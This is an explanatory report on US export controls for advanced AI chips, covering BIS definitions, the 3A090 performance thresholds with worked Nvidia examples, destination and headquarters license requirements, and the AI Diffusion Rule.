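# US Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips, the Deemed-Export Rule and the Limits on US Persons

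## What are export controls, and what counts as an export?

Export controls are government limits on sending goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries, or to particular people and organizations there. In the United States they apply to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* defines as items with both civilian uses and military, terrorist, mass-destruction or law-enforcement uses. An exporter needs a license only where a regulation requires one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, which lists what exporters may not do, opens with this principle.

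In October 2022, the United States added specific entries for AI accelerators to its export control list. These processors do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. Operators install several in each server and fill data centers with these servers. Both chatbot companies and weapons laboratories can use the same hardware.

### Why Washington began to control AI chips

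The agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. In the rule that created the new controls, BIS (2022) gave mostly military reasons. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. BIS said China was also using it for calculations to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS also cited a human-rights concern, the use of AI tools to track and monitor citizens, and China's announced intent to lead the world in AI by 2030.

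BIS gave little evidence for these uses in its explanation of the rule. Its strongest evidence was its own earlier findings about 28 Chinese organizations. The US had restricted four of them in 2015 over supercomputers that US officials believed were being used for nuclear explosive work. Those findings concern supercomputers and weapons design, and are less directly relevant to AI.

The same rule also limited what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers. BIS's older limits on Americans generally applied only when the person knew the work contributed to a forbidden use, such as a missile program. For this part of the rule, BIS argued that an American engineer often cannot tell where a chip will end up, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian and military industry. BIS therefore began to require a license for Americans to support production of the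 most advanced chips in China, even when they cannot determine how the chips will be used.

In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would deny most applications to send these chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau.

### The statute and the regulations

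BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In § 4812 of the U.S. Code, Congress directed the President to control the movement of items under US jurisdiction, whether an American or a foreigner moves them. Separately, it directed the President to control what US persons do anywhere in the world in connection with specific nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for chemical-weapon ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services.

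Congress's stated policy is to use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary. Congress also acknowledges that controls are generally less effective when one country applies them alone to goods widely available elsewhere. Under § 4813 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security, and requires licenses as appropriate.

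BIS carries this out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial and dual-use items. The State Department licenses weapons and defense services under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Treasury Department runs sanctions, which restrict dealings with whole countries or with named people and firms. This split follows the statutes. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists the Arms Export Control Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the 2018 Act among the separate authorities. One sale can fall under more than one of these programs.

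BIS's rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (the Remote Access Rule) changed the EAR when it took effect on November 19, 2026. It created several new license requirements for AI chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had set a worldwide license requirement that BIS never enforced. The basic definitions below come from BIS texts dated April to August 2026.

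### Export, reexport and transfer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines an export as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. "Item" covers software and technology as well as physical goods, so emailing a chip design abroad is an export. If a company in Texas ships a rack of AI servers to a data-center operator in Malaysia, that is an export to Malaysia even if the rack passes through Singapore. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export."

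An export doesn't require a sale. Congress applied the controls regardless of the kind of transaction, and named arrangements within a company as an example. The Texas company would still be exporting if it sent the rack to its own Malaysian subsidiary.

The rules still apply to the rack after it arrives abroad. If the operator ships it on to Vietnam, that is a reexport, a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. If the operator sells it to a firm across town, that is a transfer (in-country), which BIS defines as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. A change in end use alone is enough to count as a transfer, even if the rack stays in place and keeps the same owner.

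Anything BIS has jurisdiction over is "subject to the EAR." This includes everything located in the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain enough US content or were made using US technology. Published information and the results of fundamental research are excluded. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license, and most of the regulations deal with when a license is required.

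### Codes, lists and persons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives each entry on its control list an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit is the category and the letter is the type of item, according to BIS's *Part 772*. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components. In 4A090, the entry for computers that contain those chips, 4 stands for computers. D stands for software and E for technology. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is labeled EAR99.

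A license is BIS's authorization for a particular export, reexport or other regulated activity. A License Exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for a license.

BIS also sorts countries into lettered groups. The most important for AI chips is Country Group D:5, which consists of destinations under a US arms embargo, including China (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, December 2024). The chip rules usually name Macau alongside the group, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that China here includes Hong Kong.

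The Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports face license requirements beyond the normal ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending these controls to certain affiliates that listed parties own, then suspended it for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The suspension lasts until November 9, 2026, unless BIS extends it. An exporter dealing with a listed company's subsidiary therefore has to check whether the rule is in force.

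A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments, as well as companies and other bodies not organized in the United States. For the limits on activities, a US person is any US citizen, permanent resident or protected individual, wherever they are; any company organized under US law, including its foreign branches; and any person in the United States.

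Someone can be both a foreign person and a US person under these rules. An Indian engineer on a work visa in California is a foreign person, so showing her controlled chip technology can be an export to India. Her presence in the country also makes her a US person for as long as she stays, so the limits on US persons' activities apply to her too.

### What it means to know

Many license requirements depend on what the exporter knows about the buyer or the use. BIS has one definition of "knowledge," which also governs variants such as "know," "reason to know" and "reason to believe." A person has knowledge of a circumstance in either of these cases:

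- The person has "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur."
- The person has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence."

Under the definition, that awareness is inferred from evidence that the person consciously disregarded facts they knew, or from their willful avoidance of facts. The definition applies throughout the EAR except in Part 760, which covers foreign boycotts.

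So a seller can "know" something that nobody told it. BIS attaches no percentage to "high probability," so close cases are open to argument. The standard has been in the EAR since 1996. US law on bribing foreign officials has used the same test since 1988, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog.

*Part 732*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives guidance on how to act under this standard. Sellers should watch for "red flags," meaning circumstances that should make them suspicious, such as a customer with little business background or a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. If there are no red flags, a seller may rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate, unless a rule expressly requires more. If there are red flags, the seller must inquire, and if the answers don't explain them, it should drop the deal or take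 the matter to BIS.

A company also can't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask questions. BIS calls that self-blinding and would usually treat it as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's, even if it never reaches the managers who approve the sale.

The basic prohibition on exporting listed items applies regardless of what the exporter knows, because it depends only on the item and its destination. The prohibition on exports to forbidden end users or for forbidden end uses covers exporting "knowingly." Another prohibition bars anyone from financing, moving, storing or servicing an item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. For example, a repair technician who learns that a server was smuggled may not service it.

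### The exporter's questions, in order

BIS's guide puts an exporter's questions in sequence, and the Texas company can take its rack through them.

The company may classify the rack itself or ask BIS to do it. An honest mistake in classification doesn't remove the obligation to get a license. Here the servers contain chips powerful enough to fall under 3A090, so they fall under 4A090.

Whether an export needs a license also depends on its destination. For most listed items, the exporter finds the reasons for control in the ECCN entry and checks them against the country on BIS's Country Chart, where an X means a license is required. The destination rules for AI chips are in a separate section, § 742.6. Since November 19, 2026, they have covered Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and, on different terms, the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight notes an exemption for certain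 US-related parties in the first five countries. If the Malaysian operator qualifies, the destination alone does not require a license, and the company moves on to the next check.

To establish who will receive the item, the company checks the operator against the Entity List and BIS's list of people who have lost their export privileges. It also checks the other parties, including intermediaries, because some restrictions extend to everyone in the transaction. Finally, it checks where the operator and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that even before the new rule, the EAR restricted exports of certain advanced chips to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen company would fail this check. The operator in this example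 passes.

Whether the seller needs a license can also depend on what the operator will do with the chips. Suppose the operator rents out most of its data center's capacity to an AI developer in Beijing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a new rule, § 744.24, under which the seller needs a license if it has knowledge that the data center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to such companies. The exemption from the destination-based license requirement doesn't apply to this separate requirement.

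BIS expects the seller to obtain and keep records of how the data center checks its customers. If the data center can't or won't supply enough information, that is a red flag the seller must resolve before shipping. Under the general guidance, BIS expects much less of a seller with no cause for suspicion.

The need for authorization can also arise after delivery. If the operator signs its Beijing customer a year later and exceeds the limit, the new use is a transfer, and the operator itself needs BIS's authorization.

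If any answer indicates that a license is required, the exporter looks for a License Exception before applying for a license. These exceptions mostly cover requirements based on the item and its destination. They are generally unavailable when the requirement is based on the end user or end use, so a seller in the Texas company's position would normally have to apply.

### When the item is outside the EAR

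A person whose item and activity are not subject to the EAR has no obligations under them. US persons need to check their activities as well as their items, because some activities need a license even when the item is foreign and has no US connection. At the start of the sequence in its guide, BIS tells US persons with publicly available software to check the limits on their own activities before they send it.

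The EAR can also restrict a US person's work on a sale when they do not restrict the item being sold. Suppose a Malaysian firm builds a server that no US rule covers and sells it to a Chinese military-intelligence agency. The server would probably be an ordinary one, since BIS claims jurisdiction over many advanced chips made abroad. The EAR do not stop the firm from shipping it. But if the firm's sales manager in Kuala Lumpur is a US citizen, the manager needs a BIS license to negotiate the contract, arrange the financing or service the machine, if the manager knows whom the work will support or BIS has notified the manager. The same restriction applies to support for certain foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons projects.

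## Which chips are controlled, and how is their power measured?

How the Texas company's rack is classified depends on whether its chips meet the limits in 3A090. BIS sets the limits for processors using two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do per second. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon.

The limits apply to any type of processor. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, which reproduces the regulation as of August 12, 2026, names graphics processors (GPUs), tensor processing units, programmable logic chips and custom-built accelerators, among others. Its thresholds match those in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). National Law Review's breakdown of the later Remote Access Rule (2026) lists a change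 to a note in 3A090 about chips leaving foundries, but none to the thresholds.

### Total processing performance

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is one step repeated: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate. BIS builds its measure on it:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Advertised speeds (in "TOPS" or "FLOPS") usually include this doubling already, so TPP is usually the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. If a chip has several processing units, BIS adds up their TPPs.

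Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. If the two inputs have different lengths, the longer one counts. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying the operations per second by the bit length gives about the same result for both. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

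When a chip's results differ by bit length, the highest one counts as its TPP. Nvidia's B300 does about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives 36,000, and about 13,500 trillion at 4 bits, which gives its TPP of 54,000.

An exporter can also miscalculate TPP by using the wrong speed from the data sheet. Many AI chips can skip some multiplications by zero, and manufacturers advertise a higher "sparse" speed for work that allows this. BIS uses the "dense" speed, which assumes no multiplications are skipped. For the Nvidia H100, the sparse 8-bit speed is 3,958 trillion operations per second, double the dense speed, so using it would give twice the correct TPP.

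Total processing performance (TPP) is based on a chip's theoretical peak speed, and real programs run slower. Sellers can classify a chip from its documentation without running anything, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on the manufacturer's claims about the chip's peak speed. For some sales to China, BIS now requires an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm the specifications before export.

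### Performance density

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished chip may contain several. BIS defines performance density as:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters**

The applicable area is the total area of the chip's logic dies made with "non-planar" transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. Memory dies don't count. BIS counts the whole area of each qualifying die, including any parts the manufacturer has switched off.

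BIS uses a second measure, performance density, because a manufacturer could otherwise avoid the TPP limit by dividing a chip into smaller ones. An H100, for example, has a TPP of 15,832 on a die of 814 square millimeters. If a manufacturer sold the same circuitry as four chips of about 204 square millimeters each, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could use the four together. But each would still have the whole chip's performance density of 19.4, which is far above BIS's limit.

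### The thresholds

A processor falls under 3A090 if it meets the criteria in any row of this table, though some chips that are not for data centers are excluded.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

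Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing, Supercomputing* (2023) describes paragraph .a as covering the most powerful data-center chips and paragraph .b as covering weaker chips that are still suitable for training large AI systems. The paragraph a chip falls under affects which destinations need a license and which exceptions are available.

No processor with a TPP below 1,600 meets any row, however dense it is. This limits the protection against splitting a chip into pieces. If the H100 were split into ten pieces instead of four, each would have a TPP of 1,583, just outside the entry. The buyer would have to connect ten chips to replace one, which costs more and takes extra time to move data between them.

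### Four chips worked through

The table below applies the formulas to three Nvidia data-center chips and one gaming card. Speeds are in trillions of dense 8-bit operations per second. The H100 is the SXM version, which Nvidia makes for servers.

| Chip | Speed | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | At most about 1,716 | At least 21 | 3A090.a |
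| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | About 814 | 2.9 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a |

The H100 and B200 both meet 3A090.a.1 whatever their size, because the H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit and the B200's is more than seven times. Both TPPs match National Law Review's figures. Chipmaking equipment can print at most about 858 square millimeters in one exposure, so the B200's two dies together can't exceed about 1,716 square millimeters, and its true performance density can only be higher than the table's figure.

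The H20 is the close case. Nvidia designed it for China after BIS adopted the present thresholds, and analysts generally take it to be an H100 die with much of its computing circuitry switched off. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the 2,400 needed for 3A090.b.1. It is above 1,600, so 3A090.b.2 would apply if its performance density reached 3.2, but at 2.9 it doesn't. (The exact die area doesn't matter much here: anything over 740 square millimeters gives the same answer.)

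With its die of 814 square millimeters, Nvidia's H20 would fall under 3A090.b or .a if its TPP were 2,400 or more, and its actual TPP is only 1.3% below that threshold. Its switched-off circuitry also helps keep it outside these controls, because that circuitry still counts toward the die area and so lowers the performance density. With the same computing power on a die half the size, the H20 would have a performance density of about 5.8 and would fall under 3A090.b.

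Nvidia could at first send the H20 to China without a license because the chip fell outside 3A090, but in April 2025 BIS told the company that it needed one.

### Data-center chips and gaming cards

A note in 3A090 excludes chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. Whether the entry covers a gaming card therefore depends only on its TPP, not on its performance density.

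The RTX 4090 is a consumer graphics card, but its TPP of 5,285 is too high for the exclusion, so it falls under 3A090.a along with the H100. It gets easier terms than the H100 because, in the August 2026 eCFR text, two License Exceptions, NAC and ACA, are available for 3A090.a chips only if they are not for data centers.

Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, a version for China with about 11% fewer processing cores, which lowers its TPP to roughly 4,700. Its performance density is still about 7.7, so it would fall under 3A090.a if Nvidia designed or marketed it for data centers. As a gaming card, it is outside the entry altogether.

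The exclusion depends on what the manufacturer designs and advertises the chip for, not on how the buyer uses it. A company could train models on large numbers of gaming cards without changing the cards' classification, though a seller who knew of the plan might need a license under the end-use controls. Because the wording is "designed or marketed," a manufacturer can't get a data-center chip excluded just by advertising it to gamers.

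The distinction keeps ordinary consumer products out of the licensing system, but it is only a rough guide to whether a chip is useful for AI. Gaming cards and data-center accelerators do the same kind of arithmetic. They differ mainly in memory, in the speed of their links to other chips, and in how easily an operator can pack thousands of them together. Neither TPP nor performance density measures any of these.

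### Servers and the ".z" entries

Exporters mostly ship AI chips inside products such as circuit boards and servers. 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip meeting 3A090's limits. A product with any chip that meets 3A090.a falls under 4A090.a, and a product with any chip that meets 3A090.b falls under 4A090.b.

A server falls under 4A090 if even one chip in it meets the limits, so a server with one H100 is covered. BIS doesn't add up the chips' TPP for this purpose. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of 18,944, more than an H100, but it isn't covered because no single chip in it meets the limits. The data-center control in § 744.24 does add chips together, using "aggregate TPP."

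Many products also belong to another entry on the control list. A server that encrypts data, for example, may fall under one of the entries for information security. In October 2022, BIS covered such products with a catch-all for any other listed item that met the performance limits of 3A090 or 4A090. Companies objected to the work this required. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) published, with its revised rule, one commenter's estimate that tens of millions of items would each need analysis, marking or other handling.

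BIS replaced the catch-all with ".z" paragraphs in nine specific entries:

- 3A001.z covers chips that are also on the list for other reasons.
- 4A003.z, 4A004.z and 4A005.z cover certain other computers and related equipment.
- 5A002.z, 5A004.z and 5A992.z cover information-security hardware.
- 5D002.z and 5D992.z cover information-security software.

For example, 4A003.z covers computers and related equipment that belong in 4A003 and also meet 4A090's limits. The ".z" suffix means that the AI-chip controls apply in addition to the entry's usual controls. A gaming chip that the data-center note excludes from 3A090 also does not bring the product containing it under 4A090 or a ".z" paragraph.

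### High-bandwidth memory

The last part of the entry, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An AI processor sits idle if its memory is too slow to supply the data it needs. HBM consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor, with thousands of connections between the stack and the processor.

BIS controls HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2. This density is the memory's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by the area of the package or stack in square millimeters. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, has a bandwidth of about 819 gigabytes per second and an area of roughly 110 square millimeters, so its density is about 7.4. A stack of that size would need a bandwidth of about 220 gigabytes per second or less to avoid the control.

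The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added the control on HBM, and exporters had to comply from December 31, 2024. BIS reasoned that advanced AI models and supercomputers need the capacity and speed that HBM provides. The control also affects Chinese companies that design their own AI chips. Limits on finished processors can't stop these companies, because they don't need to buy Nvidia's, but their chips still need HBM.

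BIS applies 3A090.c to HBM sold separately and to HBM attached to a small chip that only controls it. When HBM is in the same package as a processor, and the package's main function is processing, only the processor's own figures count, so the H20's 96 gigabytes of HBM don't bring it under 3A090.c. The license requirement covers Macau and Country Group D:5. The new data-center control excludes 3A090.c items, according to National Law Review.

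### Why BIS dropped interconnect speed

The first version of the test was easier to design around. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip fell under 3A090 only if it both had processing performance equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Regulators looked at this second figure, the interconnect speed, because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly have to share results. When the links are slow, chips sit idle until the results arrive.

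But a chip had to meet both conditions to be controlled, so a manufacturer could avoid the control by lowering either one. Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the A100, had a TPP of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. For China, Nvidia introduced the A800, which had the same TPP but an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It then introduced the H800, a Chinese version of the H100 with the same TPP of 15,832 but an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

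The slower links were a handicap, but engineers could partly work around them by arranging the calculations so that the chips communicated less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In the rule that took effect in November 2023, BIS removed interconnect speed from the test and made the 4,800 figure sufficient by itself to control a chip. With that threshold alone, a buyer could have used a larger number of smaller chips instead. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS added performance density to prevent this.

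The new 3A090.a covered both of Nvidia's China chips. The H800 was far above the limit, while the A800 was only slightly above it, with a TPP of 4,992 against a threshold of 4,800 and a performance density of 6.04 against 5.92. BIS had evidently set both thresholds just below the levels of the A100 and A800.

### Chips built just under the line

Critics of fixed thresholds argue that publishing a limit lets manufacturers know exactly what they can build. Nvidia's A800, H800, H20 and RTX 4090 D support this argument, since each was a product for the Chinese market that fell below the limit then in force.

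The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has answered partly by defending narrow controls. In its 2023 replies to comments, it wrote that it wanted the controls to be as focused as possible while still meeting their security aims, and that it shared concerns about putting US companies at a disadvantage. Much lower limits would allow fewer chips like the H20, but they would also cover a wider range of ordinary commercial products. Some commenters thought the rule was already too complicated, and one wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. BIS disagreed, but said it had simplified the calculations in 3A090.

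BIS also regulates some chips below the top tier. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of chips below the main performance-density limit that sellers must report to BIS before exporting, and that BIS may restrict later. In the current entry, the data-center chips eligible for this treatment are those in 3A090.b. This is a sensible way to handle chips that narrowly miss 3A090.a, but it didn't cover the H20, which Nvidia designed to miss 3A090.b as well.

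In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried another approach when it relaxed its licensing policy for China. The easier review covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000 that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This removes the incentive to design a new chip just under 21,000, which would come too late to qualify. BIS could set this limit because it was choosing which existing products could have easier terms. It's harder to see how 3A090 itself could work that way, since it has to apply to chips nobody has designed yet.

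The criticism applies most strongly to the 2022 test, which Nvidia met with the A800 and H800 by reducing interconnect speed while keeping all of the processing performance. To get the H20 under the 2023 limits, Nvidia had to remove about 85% of the H100's TPP, so a buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100. A chip just under the limit is much less of a problem if the limit forces a cut that large.

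The 2023 test left out memory. The H20's memory moves about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with about 3,350 for the H100. A chatbot has to read much of its model's data for each new piece of text it writes, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer. The H20 is therefore a poor substitute for the H100 for training a model, but a much better one for running it. Similarly, the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, even though its memory is over 40% faster.

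BIS's January 2026 licensing policy added a memory limit to the TPP limit: total memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. But the August 2026 text of 3A090.a and .b still has no memory test, so a processor with a low enough TPP stays outside the entry however fast its memory is.

The effect of fixed limits also changes as technology improves. The best chip that Nvidia can sell without meeting 3A090 falls further behind its best chip overall, and the B300's TPP is already about 23 times the H20's. Meanwhile, consumer products get closer to the limits. The RTX 4090 already had a TPP over 4,800 when it went on sale in October 2022, the month BIS introduced the controls.

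## When is a license needed, and when is it granted?

An exporter may need a license for a chip or server that meets the thresholds in 3A090 or 4A090, because of either the destination country or the location of the recipient's headquarters. When a license is needed, the chance of getting one varies. For example, BIS starts out expecting to approve an application for Kazakhstan and to refuse one for Russia.

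### Requirements by destination

Exporters need a license to ship these items to Macau or to any country in BIS's Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country is also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this as the return of an earlier requirement. BIS extended its 2022 controls on China to the three groups in November 2023. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists the countries covered then, including Egypt, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

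On November 19, 2026, BIS extended the destination-based license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the new total at about 45 countries. Shipping to Germany or Japan still does not by itself require a license.

In the Remote Access Rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion," in which chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a forbidden one. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, says most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years went through Southeast Asia. That doesn't explain why Brazil is included, and BIS's summary of the rule gives no separate reason.

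The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also warned that its responses to governments that tolerate evasion of the rule could include import restrictions, further license requirements and Entity List designations for the foreign companies involved.

### US-owned recipients in the five countries

The new requirement for the five countries doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The Texas company can therefore ship the rack to an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary without a license, but it needs one to ship to an independent Malaysian telecom company.

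The exporter has to report the shipments it makes under this exclusion. According to National Law Review, each monthly report must identify:

- the parties and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and ECCN, down to the paragraph
- its TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so exporters have little time to report shipments made near the end of a month. The report on December 2026 shipments, for example, is due on January 4, 2027.

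Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the exclusion leaves other export controls in place, so the data center control still applies to American-owned operators.

The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Hendrichs expected the requirement to affect anyone in the region who wants to own chips, including telecom companies, research institutes and government AI projects. Firms that rent capacity from an American cloud provider would be less affected.

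According to A&O Shearman, shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule may go ahead on the old terms if they arrive within 30 days of publication, by December 19, 2026.

### The United Arab Emirates

Holland & Knight, A&O Shearman and Legal 500 report that the November rule has a separate license requirement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The requirement results from a change BIS made in July. Some summaries of the rule, including National Law Review's, list the five new countries but don't mention the UAE.

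Until then, the UAE needed no special mention because it belonged to Country Group D:4. In July 2026, BIS (2026) moved it out of D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, which made many kinds of American goods easier to export there. The change would have ended the usual license requirement for AI chips sent to the UAE. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains how BIS avoided this. For the more powerful chips, in 3A090.a, BIS relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which was still in the regulations although BIS wasn't otherwise enforcing it. For chips in 3A090.b, it added a new requirement. When BIS removed the worldwide requirement in November, it had to name the UAE to keep the country covered.

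Exporters need a license to ship AI chips to the UAE unless the ultimate consignee and all end users are on a list of approved parties. That list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740, includes the UAE government, the Emirati AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42. It also includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval. Covington reports that it expires on April 6, 2027, unless they become US companies by then. Other parties can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days. A company that isn't on the list can still receive chips under a license, and BIS reviews those license applications with a presumption of approval.

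American ownership matters less in the UAE than in the five new countries. Any company with a US parent can qualify in Malaysia, but in the UAE every end user of the chips, including American companies, has to be on the list.

### Companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country

Section 744.23 of the regulations sets the license requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 countries, wherever they operate. BIS introduced the requirement in 2023 to stop companies from getting controlled chips through their foreign branches.

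For about a year, it was unclear whether this requirement still covered the most powerful chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the separate tests for 3A090.a chips with a single worldwide license requirement, leaving the headquarters test in the text only for the weaker chips in 3A090.b. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the worldwide requirement, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia seemed to need a license for the weaker chips but not for the stronger ones.

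BIS can't have intended that result, but exporters could find support for it in the text. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement applied (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). According to Covington, BIS interprets the headquarters requirement for 3A090.b chips as also covering 3A090.a chips.

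NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips exporters had sent to such companies in the meantime. The guidance didn't require data centers to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them.

In November, BIS went further and wrote that the headquarters requirement had always covered some sales to other companies on behalf of a D:5-headquartered company, such as when a Chinese company pays for the chips or rents more than half of a data center's computing power. It advised companies that had violated this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's position on these past arrangements "contestable." That objection is reasonable, at least for exporters who relied on the older text, because its phrase "for an entity" can mean either that the entity receives the chips or that someone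 else receives them on its behalf.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled how much AI computing power each country could buy. BIS published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The compliance date for most of its requirements was May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025).

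Its provisions stayed in the regulations until November 2026. eCFR's *Regional stability* (2026), which reproduces the text as of June 8, 2026, shows how they would have worked. Every country needed a license for 3A090.a chips, and BIS sorted the applications into three tiers:

- BIS presumed it would approve applications for a short list of favored countries and for companies headquartered there.
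- Most other countries had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. BIS presumed it would approve applications up to that total and would deny them afterward.
- Macau and the D:5 countries stayed under a presumption of denial, to which BIS later added the H200 policy.

The allocation was enough for about 50,000 H100s. A government could get up to twice that amount by giving the United States assurances. The rule also created exceptions for small orders and for some companies in favored countries.

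BIS put AI model weights under export control for the first time with a new entry, ECCN 4E091. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. The entry required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. BIS reviewed applications for end users headquartered outside the favored countries with a presumption of denial.

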